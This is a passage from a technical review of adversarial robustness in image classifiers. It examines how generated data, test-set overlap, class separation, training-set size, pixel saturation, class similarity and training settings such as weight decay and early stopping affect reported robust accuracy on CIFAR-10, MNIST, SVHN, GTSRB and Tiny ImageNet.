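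One likely reason for the small gain on Tiny ImageNet is that the generator learned from 500 photographs per class, compared with 5,000 on CIFAR-10. A million generated images also provide only 5,000 per class on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 100,000 on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues report no larger set for Tiny ImageNet, so more images and longer training might increase the 1.84-point gain.

The fourth network scores 7.90 points higher than the second under attack and 11.57 points higher on clean images. Its generator was trained on all of ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), or about 1,280 per class. The generator was therefore trained on about 256,000 photographs of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, rather than the 100,000 in Tiny ImageNet's own training set, and on about a million photographs of other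 classes.

The classifier never trained on those extra photographs, but it received information from them through the generator. Given the label "tabby", the generator produces cats for the classifier to train on. Their coats and poses reflect about 1,280 photographs of tabbies, while the fur, grass and lighting may also reflect photographs from other classes. Gowal and colleagues prove that generated images can train a network as well as real ones if they carry correct labels and follow the true distribution of images. A perfect generator trained on ImageNet would thus amount to an unlimited supply of new ImageNet photographs. Real generators fall short of this, but training them on more photographs can bring them closer.

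The 7.90-point difference can't be attributed to the outside photographs alone, because the share of real images in each batch also fell from 40% to 20%. Wang and colleagues trained the Tiny ImageNet generator themselves but used a ready-made ImageNet generator from EDM's developers, and the two may differ in quality for reasons other than their training data. The type of generator also matters. With the same outside data, training on EDM's images gave a score 4.64 points higher than training on the older model's images, even with half the batch size and half the epochs.

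A better comparison would include a WRN-28-10 trained on the roughly 256,000 real ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes, shrunk to 64 × 64. If that network also reached 31%, the generator would have no advantage over using the outside photographs directly.

Readers can easily miss that these results depend on outside data. In their abstract, Gowal and colleagues describe generators trained only on the original training set and list Tiny ImageNet among the datasets, but the generator for that dataset was trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues state this exception when they describe their experiments. In a table of results "without external data", the correct figure is 23.40%, not 31.30%.

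### Whether the test photographs were in the generator's training set

Outside data makes a comparison unfair. The score itself would also be unreliable if the generator's training data included the test photographs.

Nobody seems to have published which part of ImageNet the Tiny ImageNet validation images came from. Tiny ImageNet has 100 held-out images per class, 50 for validation and 50 for testing, so they can't all come from ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 per class. But the 50 used for validation could all come from either ImageNet's validation set or its training set. Anyone with both datasets could settle the question by shrinking ImageNet's training photographs to 64 × 64 and looking for matches.

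Even the first possibility would leave a little overlap. *When does dough become a bagel?* found exact copies of 797 (1.6%) of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in its training set. Near copies, such as cropped versions or other pictures from the same photo shoot, were also common. At a rate of 1.6%, about 160 of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 validation images would have an exact copy in ImageNet's training set, whereas all 10,000 would under the second possibility.

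*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on ImageNet's validation images and found that clean accuracy was 14.11 points higher on images with near-identical copies in the training data than on images without them. If the same gap applied here, an overlap of 1.6% would raise clean accuracy by about 0.2 points, but a complete overlap could raise it by 14. Some of the gap may exist because widely copied photographs are easier to recognise. There is no matching estimate for robust accuracy.

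The danger is greatest for networks pretrained on ImageNet. *Almost Bayesian* (2025), for example, starts from ImageNet-trained networks, enlarges Tiny ImageNet's images to 224 × 224 and at first trains only a new final layer. If the validation images are in ImageNet's training set, such a network has already trained on all of them, at higher resolution and with the correct labels. Its accuracy on those images would then be weak evidence of its accuracy on new photographs.

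A generator could expose the classifier to validation photographs only indirectly, by reproducing them closely, and a useful generator mostly makes new images. But a million generated images is about four for every ImageNet photograph of these 200 classes, so some could be near copies. Searching the generated images would show how many are. The 23.40% result doesn't have this problem, because its generator learned only from Tiny ImageNet's training images.

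### Smaller images and a smaller radius

Some researchers reduce Tiny ImageNet images to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdaGAT* and trained a WRN-34-10 without generated data. The model's best accuracy under ten-step PGD was 9.25%. They write that they cropped the images, which preserves detail but keeps only a quarter of each picture and can cut off much of the object. Shrinking the images would keep the whole object but lose detail.

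Neither reduction can make the task easier in principle. A network that classifies 32 × 32 images, in which each pixel is the average of four original pixels, can also classify the 64 × 64 originals if we average the pixels first. An attacker who changes each of the four pixels by at most 8/255 can change their average by at most 8/255, so the combined network is at least as robust as the original. The same argument works for a fixed crop, because a network can ignore the rest of the picture. The best possible robust accuracy on the larger images is therefore at least as high as on the smaller ones.

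The 9.25% also comes from a different test than the 31.30%. Liu and colleagues don't state the radius, and say only that they took their attack settings from an earlier method. Ten-step PGD is an especially lenient test on Tiny ImageNet, where You and Lee's TRADES network scored 21.76% under ten-step PGD and 16.33% under AutoAttack, a drop of a quarter. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 trained with TRADES fell by less than a tenth, from 54.25% to 50.16%. Liu and colleagues also give a score of 7.21% for the same network, but they attribute it to an attack by Carlini and Wagner in their table and to AutoAttack in their text.

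A smaller perturbation radius raises robust accuracy. Work on adapting vision-language models such as CLIP often uses an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, and Melis and colleagues use the same radius with ordinary image classifiers. Their adversarially trained seven-layer network, which used no outside data, scored 33.16% on Tiny ImageNet under AutoAttack.

The seven-layer network's robust accuracy is 1.9 points higher than the 31.30% of Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10, but against an attack one eighth the size. Its clean accuracy was only 46.78%, and the attack at 1/255 lowered that by 13.6 points. The WRN-28-10 had 65.19% clean accuracy and lost 33.9 points at 8/255. If its accuracy fell evenly as the radius grew, it would score about 61% at 1/255. The seven-layer design would probably do much worse at 8/255, since on CIFAR-10 it scored 30 points lower at that radius than at 2/255.

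Results for adapted CLIP models need the same adjustment for radius. They also depend on far more than Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 training images, because CLIP was first trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web, which may include some of the test photographs.

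## Why the same training gives different results on different datasets

After adversarial training at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, 18-layer networks reach about 58% accuracy under AutoAttack on GTSRB, 47% or 48% at the best epoch on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and mostly 12% to 18% on Tiny ImageNet. On MNIST, a much smaller network reaches far higher robust accuracy at a much larger radius.

Results could differ because of the distance between classes, the amount of training data, the spread of pixel values or the similarity of the classes. Comparing datasets can't separate these causes, because the datasets differ in all of them. Experiments that change one property of a single dataset are more informative, but they exist mainly for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

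### Class separation

If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the midpoint between them. A classifier can give the midpoint only one label, so it will be wrong for at least one of the two images. Robust accuracy might therefore be harder to achieve on datasets whose classes lie close together.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a dataset r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. They searched each training set for the closest two images from different classes, measured in ℓ∞ distance. In SVHN they first had to set aside three of the 73,257 images (two copies of one picture with different labels, and one very noisy picture). The last column below gives each distance divided by twice the usual perturbation radius, so a value under 1 would rule out perfect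 robustness at that radius.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Usual ℓ∞ radius | Distance divided by twice the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 8/255 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 8/255 | 3.4 |

MNIST has the smallest class separation relative to the perturbation radius, yet the highest robust accuracy. CIFAR-10's ratio of separation to radius is more than twice SVHN's, but WideResNets trained without generated data have robust accuracies within a point of each other on the two datasets. Separation therefore can't explain the differences. Yang and colleagues' table can hide this because it lists MNIST with a smaller radius, 0.1. At that radius, MNIST's ratio is 3.7, the highest of the three, so separation seems to explain its high robust accuracy.

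A ratio above 1 does guarantee that a perfectly robust classifier exists, and the proof is short. Let the classifier give every input the label of the nearest class. Take a cat image x, and let an attacker move it by less than r to x′. The altered image is still less than r from a cat, namely x itself. Every dog image was at least 2r from x, so by the triangle inequality

$$\text{dist}(x', \text{dog}) \;\ge\; \text{dist}(x, \text{dog}) - \text{dist}(x, x') \;>\; 2r - r = r$$

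An image of a cat is still nearest to the class "cat" after any change the attacker is allowed to make. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training comes from current methods and isn't inherent in these datasets.

The proof requires the distance to every image a class could contain, but a real classifier has only a finite sample. A new photograph of a cat could be 0.4 from the nearest training cat and 0.3 from the nearest training dog. The nearest-class rule would then label it a dog, even though both distances exceed CIFAR-10's minimum distance between classes, 0.212. Yang and colleagues found that test images are also far from training images of other classes (at least 0.220 on CIFAR-10), but this doesn't show that they are close to training images of their own class.

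*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between showing that a robust network exists and learning one through training. It proves that a two-layer network of a special design can be certifiably robust on every image of a separated dataset by memorising the images, with each hidden unit measuring the distance from the input to one stored image. When deeper networks of the same design were trained on CIFAR-10, they reached 40.06% certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, up from 33.30% with an earlier training method.

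The minimum distance between images of different classes depends on a single pair, so one mislabelled duplicate lowers it to zero. On MNIST, the ℓ∞ distance between two digits can't exceed 1, so at radius 0.3 the ratio of this minimum to twice the radius can't exceed 1.7. The minimum also covers only images in the dataset. No MNIST training digit lies within 0.6 of one from another class, yet people gave about a quarter of MNIST digits a different label after hand-made changes within 0.3.

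### How much data robustness needs

These three datasets each have between 50,000 and 75,000 standard training images, so their sizes alone can't explain much. But some datasets may need more images than others to reach the same robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that two problems can differ in this way even when they are equally easy without an attacker.

The Gaussian model has two classes, and each image has d values. Images in one class are a fixed pattern θ plus random noise, and images in the other are −θ plus random noise. The pattern's values are about 1 in size. The noise can be several times larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4), where d^(1/4) is about 7.4 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 values. A linear classifier trained on a single image can still have at most 1% error, because it combines weak evidence about the class from thousands of values.

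An attacker can make them add up the other way. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, over a range of radii, the number n of training images needed for robust classification satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where c and c′ are constants. The lower bound holds for every possible training method. From a few noisy images, a learner can form only a cautious estimate of θ, with every entry close to zero. If every entry is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from the images of one class and add it to those of the other. The altered images then carry nothing that the learner could have learned to use, and its error rises to 50%.

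In the second model, every value is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. One training image is again enough without an attacker. Linear classifiers again need many more images to be robust, but a classifier that first replaces each value with its sign still needs only one, because a change smaller than 1 cannot flip a value's sign. MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels resemble this model.

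The Gaussian formula can't describe MNIST. MNIST has about a quarter as many values per image as CIFAR-10, which halves √d, but its squared radius is about 91 times as large. If both datasets followed the Gaussian model, MNIST would need far more images than CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because pixel values aren't in the model's units, but MNIST so clearly needs fewer images in practice that the units hardly matter.

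Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and tested them with 20 steps of PGD. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more training images than reaching the same accuracy on clean images. The result was clearest on SVHN because its "extra" digits allowed training sets of more than 600,000 images. Clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. For each subset size, they reported the best test result over several networks and training radii, so the reported accuracies are slightly optimistic.

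A network short of data does much better on its training images than on new ones. Yang and colleagues measured this for ordinary adversarial training, with ten steps of PGD:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.9% | 97.2% | 2.7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 79.9% | 54.2% | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.5% | 43.5% | 49.9 |

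The CIFAR-10 network resists the attack on nearly all its training images but on far fewer new ones. A larger network doesn't fix this by itself. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested a 28-layer WideResNet at three widths. From the narrowest to the widest, robust accuracy rose from 32.4% to 90.3% on the training images. On the test images, it rose from 35.0% to 45.5% at the middle width, then fell to 43.2% at the widest. When they varied the number of training images, robust test accuracy stopped improving at about 27,000 on MNIST but was still rising at 50,000 on CIFAR-10.

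Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, can narrow the gap between training and test performance without improving test robust accuracy much. When Yang and colleagues added it to ordinary adversarial training on SVHN, the gap shrank from 25.7 points to 6.5, but test robust accuracy rose by only 3.7 points. Most of the change came from worse performance on the training images. TRADES gained more from dropout, about five points on SVHN and four on CIFAR-10 at its strongest penalty.

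The best evidence that CIFAR-10 has too few images is that adding generated data raised one transformer's robust accuracy by 16.7 points. Tiny ImageNet, with 500 images per class, probably also has too few. Its large gain from a generator trained on all of ImageNet suggests this, but nobody seems to have repeated the subset experiment on Tiny ImageNet.

GTSRB has the least varied training data of the five datasets, because its 39,209 training photographs show only about 1,300 physical signs. Yet the same kind of network's robust accuracy is about ten percentage points higher on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. Traffic signs must need fewer examples than animals do, perhaps because all stop signs share one design and so vary less than cats.

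### Changing the pixels and keeping the picture

Ding and colleagues directly tested whether the spread of pixel values matters, as the Gaussian and binary models suggest. They made MNIST less black-and-white and CIFAR-10 more so, while keeping the pictures recognisable. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on images from that version.

To smooth MNIST, they blurred each digit and kept the brighter of the original and blurred values at every pixel, which gives the strokes grey edges. To saturate CIFAR-10, they pushed each pixel value x away from mid-grey:

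$$\hat{x} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At p = 2 the image is unchanged. At p = 4, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72, and at p = 16 it becomes 0.91. At p = ∞ every value is 0 or 1.

The MNIST networks below are small convolutional ones, tested with 40 steps of PGD at ℓ∞ radius 0.3. The CIFAR-10 networks are WRN-28-4s, tested with 10 steps at 8/255.

| Version | Ordinary training: clean | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
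|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 (greyer) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
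| CIFAR-10, p = ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Most of these changes hardly affect the results of ordinary training. Robust accuracy, however, changes by 15 points on MNIST and by more than 45 on CIFAR-10, with the same labels, number of images and radius. No other experiment on these datasets shows such a large effect from a single property.

PGD is a weak test, and nearly binary inputs are known to hide gradients, so the high scores deserve some suspicion. On MNIST, a proof removes most of that suspicion. Ding and colleagues trained a certifiable network on the rounded digits, and its certified accuracy at 0.3 was 97.0%, compared with 62.3% for the same method on the original digits. For fully saturated CIFAR-10, the score is plausible even without a proof, because rounding at 0.5 would undo any change of up to 8/255, so a classifier that rounds would keep all its clean accuracy. The network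 at p = 16 has almost the same scores as the one at p = ∞, so it has probably learned to do something similar.

Saturation changes what an attacker can do within a radius of 8/255. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.48 and 0.52, an attacker can erase the edge between them by moving each by 0.02. Saturation at p = 4 moves them to 0.40 and 0.60, too far apart for the attacker to close the gap. Two dark pixels, or two pale ones, move closer together instead. Ding and colleagues attacked the images after saturating them, so saturation is not a defence for ordinary photographs. Saturating a photograph after an attack would also widen the attacker's changes around mid-grey.

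They also tested two simple explanations of their results, and both failed:

- **Less room for the attack.** A pixel at 0 can only go up, so the attacker has fewer options on saturated images. When Ding and colleagues let the attack leave the valid range of pixel values, robust accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10. On rounded MNIST it fell by two points.
- **Greater distance between classes.** Saturation moves images apart in ℓ2 distance, and robust accuracy rises with that distance. But when Ding and colleagues lowered the contrast of the original and the rounded digits until their classes were as close as those of a smoothed version, robust accuracy was 94.6% for the original digits, 98.6% for the rounded ones and 91.3% for the smoothed ones.

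The second test is stronger evidence against class separation as the explanation than a comparison between datasets, because the pictures are the same and the distance between classes is equal. It also fits the threshold account of MNIST. The rounded digits lose contrast, but their black and white pixels are still 0.82 apart, more than twice the radius, so a threshold between them still works. Smoothing leaves grey pixels that an attacker can push across the threshold.

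Much smaller changes to a dataset, such as changes in brightness, can also affect robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened CIFAR-10 with gamma correction, clean accuracy stayed almost the same but robust accuracy varied widely. Brightness differences probably also help explain why published GTSRB scores vary, since papers prepared the dataset's dark photographs differently, but nobody has tested this on GTSRB.

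A dataset can be harder to classify than another but easier to make robust. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothes, Ding and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 81.2% clean accuracy and 65.3% robust accuracy. When they reduced each picture to its outlines, clean accuracy under ordinary training fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but robust accuracy under adversarial training rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

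### Similar classes and unequal robustness

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) concluded in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* that both the images and the task affect robustness. They blended each MNIST digit half-and-half with a CIFAR-10 photograph, then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object in the same kind of image. But they used ordinary training and attacked only with FGSM, so the result may not carry over to adversarially trained networks.

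Robust accuracy also differs greatly between classes in the same dataset. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) breaks down the results of a CIFAR-10 network, trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, by class.

| Class | Accuracy under a transferred attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 87.7% | 71.6% |
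| Truck | 86.4% | 66.8% |
| Airplane | 84.5% | 63.8% |
| Ship | 87.6% | 63.1% |
| Horse | 82.9% | 59.5% |
| Frog | 86.3% | 57.4% |
| Bird | 71.0% | 39.1% |
| Dog | 69.2% | 38.6% |
| Deer | 78.9% | 36.7% |
| Cat | 68.3% | 25.3% |

Under PGD, accuracy averages 66% on the four vehicle classes and 43% on the six animal classes. The overall 52% therefore depends heavily on how many of CIFAR-10's classes are animals. A weak attack hides much of this difference, since the best and worst classes are 19 points apart under the transferred attack and 46 under PGD.

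Most errors occur between classes that look alike. Models confuse attacked cats and dogs with each other, while in a similar dataset they misclassified almost no attacked dogs as trucks. On SVHN, they often confuse 6 and 8. Tian and colleagues found that the largest gap between classes on MNIST was only six points.

Cats and deer were also the weakest classes in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), and the pattern is similar across training methods. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this pattern comes from the dataset itself. Its results under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 show how far average accuracy can exceed accuracy on the weakest classes. The last column gives accuracy on the single worst class for CIFAR-10 and on the worst 20 of the 200 classes for Tiny ImageNet.

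| Dataset and network | Training | Average | Weakest classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary adversarial training | 46.44% | 16.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 48.17% | 25.90% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Distillation from a larger robust network | 51.25% | 25.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Zhao and colleagues' distillation | 50.25% | 31.00% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | Distillation from a larger robust network | 18.78% | 0.90% |
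| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | Zhao and colleagues' distillation | 17.70% | 2.30% |

On Tiny ImageNet, a robust accuracy of 0.90% on the worst 20 classes means that the network classifies only nine of 1,000 attacked images correctly, so it is effectively defenceless on a tenth of the classes. The true figure is probably a little higher, because each class has only 50 test images and some classes are among the worst 20 by bad luck. A class with a true robust accuracy of 5% has an 8% chance of scoring zero. Weakness on clean images also explains part of the result, since the worst 20 classes average only 15.60% even without an attack.

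Training can narrow the gap, so the dataset isn't its only cause. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on softened labels, which assign less than full confidence to the correct class. When they softened the labels of easy classes more and those of hard classes less, PGD accuracy on the two weakest classes rose from 24.2% and 30.9% to 30.2% and 39.1%, while the average barely changed. Their distillation method applies the same idea and gains 5.5 points on the worst CIFAR-10 class but loses one point of average accuracy.

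Merging similar classes would raise any network's accuracy because some errors would no longer count. In Tian and colleagues' results, the network misclassifies 747 of the 1,000 cats and 614 of the 1,000 dogs under PGD. If all of those errors were confusions between cats and dogs, merging the two classes would add 13.6 points to average accuracy. The real gain would be smaller because some of the errors involve other animals, and an attacker who gets no credit for getting a cat classified as a dog can try for a deer instead. Measuring the gain would require rerunning the attack with the merged labels.

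Merging classes also makes guessing easier. If the only classes are "animal" and "vehicle", a network that always answers "animal" has 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at any radius. On GTSRB, merging the eight speed limits would remove both the hardest distinctions and the most useful ones. *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), reports that finer labels may help a network learn robust features, so it is better to merge classes after training than before.

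### Which explanation fits which dataset

Below, "tested" means that someone changed the property in an experiment, "measured" means that someone recorded it without changing it, and "inferred" means that the conclusion comes from other datasets or indirect evidence.

| Dataset | Class separation | Amount of data | Pixel values | Similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Measured; predicts low robustness, which is wrong | Tested; enough images | Tested; the main reason for its high scores | Measured; small gaps between classes |
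| CIFAR-10 | Measured; ample, so not the obstacle | Tested; too few images | Tested; a large effect | Measured; animals far weaker than vehicles |
| SVHN | Measured; narrow but sufficient | Tested; robust accuracy needs more images than clean accuracy | Inferred; same labels as MNIST, greyer images | Measured; similar digits confused |
| GTSRB | Never measured | Inferred; few physical signs, yet fairly high scores | Inferred; brightness probably matters | Inferred; distinct shapes help, speed limits hurt |
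| Tiny ImageNet | Never measured | Inferred; too few images per class | Never measured | Measured; near-zero robustness on the weakest classes |

Xiong and colleagues note that most studies examine one dataset property at a time, although the properties are hard to change separately. For example, saturating CIFAR-10 changes its pixel values, but it also moves the classes apart and probably reduces the number of images a network needs. They also note that class separation has no standard measure. Ding and colleagues could rule out the distance between classes as a sufficient explanation for the different results, but they could not identify what else explains them.

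Simple experiments could fill several of the empty or inferred cells. A nearest-neighbour search would measure the class separation of GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, and it might find images from different classes that are very close together. For example, if every pixel in two night-time photographs of different signs lies between 0 and 15 on the 0-to-255 scale, the photographs are less than 16/255 apart, and no classifier can be robust on both at 8/255. Saturating SVHN images, which pushes their pixels towards black or white, would show whether grey pixels explain why SVHN results differ from MNIST results. On GTSRB, researchers could remove whole physical signs from the training set instead of single photographs, and measure how quickly robust accuracy falls.

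## When one training method can be said to beat another

Papers that propose a training method usually compare it with older ones on the same datasets. Differences in training settings, in how each method responds to the chosen attack and in luck can still change the measured accuracy by more than the claimed gain. Many claimed gains are small. For example, adding You and Lee's new loss to PGD training raised a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points, from 48.33% to 49.91%. Unless stated otherwise, all results below are for ℓ∞ radius 8/255 and networks trained without extra data.

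### When training stops

Ordinary training can usually continue indefinitely without reducing a network's test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that prolonged adversarial training does reduce robust accuracy on test images. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy rose suddenly when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, and soon began to fall. This decline, called robust overfitting, reached 8.2 points by the end of training on CIFAR-10 and 6.6 on SVHN. It was smaller against ℓ2 attacks of radius 128/255, at 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on SVHN.

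The discovery changed how people understood TRADES, which had seemed far better than Mądry and colleagues' PGD training. The published TRADES code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops one epoch later, close to the peak. Mądry and colleagues trained to the end. Rice and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with both methods and measured robust accuracy under PGD at both points:

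| Training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.9% | 49.4% |

TRADES and PGD are within a point of each other in both columns. But TRADES leads by 7.3 points if its best checkpoint is compared with the last PGD one, and PGD leads by 7.4 if its best checkpoint is compared with the last TRADES one. Under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, the best PGD checkpoint scored 57.7%, about a point above the published TRADES result.

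Rice and colleagues chose these best checkpoints using the test images, which slightly inflates the scores. They then showed that using the test images was unnecessary. When they set aside 1,000 training images to choose the checkpoint, a PreActResNet-18 scored 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images.

They also tried to prevent the decline. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly made the decline smoother but did not prevent it, and the peak was lower. Penalties on large weights, covering part of each training image and blending pairs of images all helped somewhat, but none worked better than early stopping. Only adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier improved on early stopping alone. The two together raised robust accuracy to 59.8%. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that robust overfitting disappears with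 500,000 such images, so a remedy that helps when there is no extra data may not help a method trained with it.

### Weight decay and other neglected settings

Early stopping explains only part of the gap between old and new results, since Rice and colleagues' PGD training did better than Mądry and colleagues' even without it. Because this difference was unexplained, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300 and the batch size from 32 to 256. Four of the methods used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005.

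Weight decay is the penalty on large weights w in the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w\|_2^2$$

According to *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022), a network may overfit if the weight decay coefficient λ is too small. If λ is too large, the weights stay so small that the network fits even the training images poorly. The three common values differ little, but Pang and colleagues found that a slight change in weight decay can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Networks with a smaller weight decay learned faster and then overfitted more. Lowering the learning rate before the overfitting began did not remove the difference, and a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the best robustness.

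The seven-point difference from weight decay is more than four times the gain from You and Lee's loss. If a paper trains a new method with a weight decay of 0.0005 and copies an older method's result from a paper that used 0.0001, the new method can score higher even if it contributes nothing. Pang and colleagues found a gap of about five points between the settings in the TRADES code and those of Rice and colleagues. The two settings differ in weight decay, in the random noise that starts each attack, and in whether the network normalises its internal values with statistics from the current batch or with a running average. The choice of normalisation statistics changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in separate tests on six architectures, so it can't explain much of the gap.

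Other settings had effects of very different sizes:

| Change from the standard settings | Network | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size 512 instead of 128 | WRN-34-10 | PGD, 10 steps | 56.60% | 50.17% |
| The same, with the learning rate raised in proportion | WRN-34-10 | PGD, 10 steps | 56.60% | 55.49% |
| Adam optimiser instead of gradient descent with momentum | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51% | 44.04% |
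| Softened labels (smoothing of 0.3) | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51% | 49.24% |
| Learning rate raised gradually over the first 10 epochs | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51% | 48.26% |

The first two rows show why changing a single setting can mislead. The larger batch lowers accuracy by 6.4 points at the old learning rate but by only 1.1 at a suitable one. Pang and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and warn that their preferred values may not carry over to other datasets.

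### Rerunning the older methods

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reran more than twenty methods, most of them fast methods that use one-step attacks. They kept the networks, the number of epochs (100) and the rule for choosing the checkpoint the same for every method, and trained each method three times. Their recipe also includes weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses the averaged network for testing.

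Weight averaging mattered more than most of the methods. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of ordinary PGD training from 44.33% to 50.49%. Early stopping can't explain this gain, because Pan and Yao chose both checkpoints on held-out images. Fourteen of the nineteen fast methods beat PGD training by a point or more when it lacked weight averaging, but none beat it when it used weight averaging too.

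A different approach is to tune the older methods more than the new one. *SORA* (2026) uses one set of hyperparameters for its fast training method on every dataset and network, but gives the older methods their authors' recommended values and some further tuning. If the new method still does better, the result is more convincing than if it had been carefully tuned. However, limited computing power restricted the search, and the older methods had no extra tuning on one medical dataset.

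### Baselines that disagree

Ordinary PGD training is the baseline in most comparisons, but its score on Tiny ImageNet is not well established. All the networks below are PreActResNet-18s, and the test is always PGD with 50 steps, which You and Lee and Lin repeat from ten starting points.

| Study | Training | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asante and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | not given | 37.18% | 8.81% |
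| Lin | PGD, 2 steps | 30 | 46.43% | 20.72% |
| You and Lee | PGD, 10 steps | 100 | 43.15% | 21.44% |
| Pan and Yao | PGD | 100 | 51.37% | 22.78% |
| Pan and Yao | PGD with weight averaging | 100 | 48.07% | 26.15% |

The lowest figure is from *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026). The second is from Lin's thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), in which another experiment with the same kind of training gave 20.42%. Oddly, ten-step training scores less than half as much as two-step training, which normally gives a weaker defence.

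The radius is the same in both studies, so it can't be the cause. The test attack should have raised Asante and colleagues' score, since they don't mention using restarts. Image size is a more plausible cause, because their main text doesn't give it and Liu and colleagues had a similarly low score (9.25%) with images reduced to 32 × 32. But Asante and colleagues also report only 36.09% for PGD training on CIFAR-10, where the images are already 32 × 32, while You and Lee's ResNet-18 scored 51.82% there under a stronger version of the attack.

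The networks that Asante and colleagues trained without any attack reached 83.46% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.53% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 94.64% and 63.27% in You and Lee's study. Something in their general training setup must be holding all their networks back, probably a short training schedule. PGD training on CIFAR-10 took Asante and colleagues 19 minutes, while You and Lee needed 2.3 hours for 100 epochs, though on different hardware.

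Training for too long can also weaken a baseline. In Lin's thesis, a one-step method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.31% with the usual schedule and 37.38% after 200 epochs. The network trained for 200 epochs still had a clean accuracy of 83.23%. Asante and colleagues' PGD-trained network had a clean accuracy of only 73.87%, which fits too little training better than too much.

The weak baseline matters because Asante and colleagues propose an alternative to it. Their method attacks only 20% to 30% of the images in each batch, choosing those whose logits change the most under a harmless alteration, such as a flip or a shifted crop, relative to the size of the alteration. On Tiny ImageNet it scored 13.70%, which is 4.9 points above their PGD baseline but well below the results in other papers. On MNIST at radius 0.3, where their baseline of 93.86% is in line with other work, the new method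 scored 93.74% and didn't beat it. The method may well save training time, but it has not yet been shown to improve robustness over a properly trained network.

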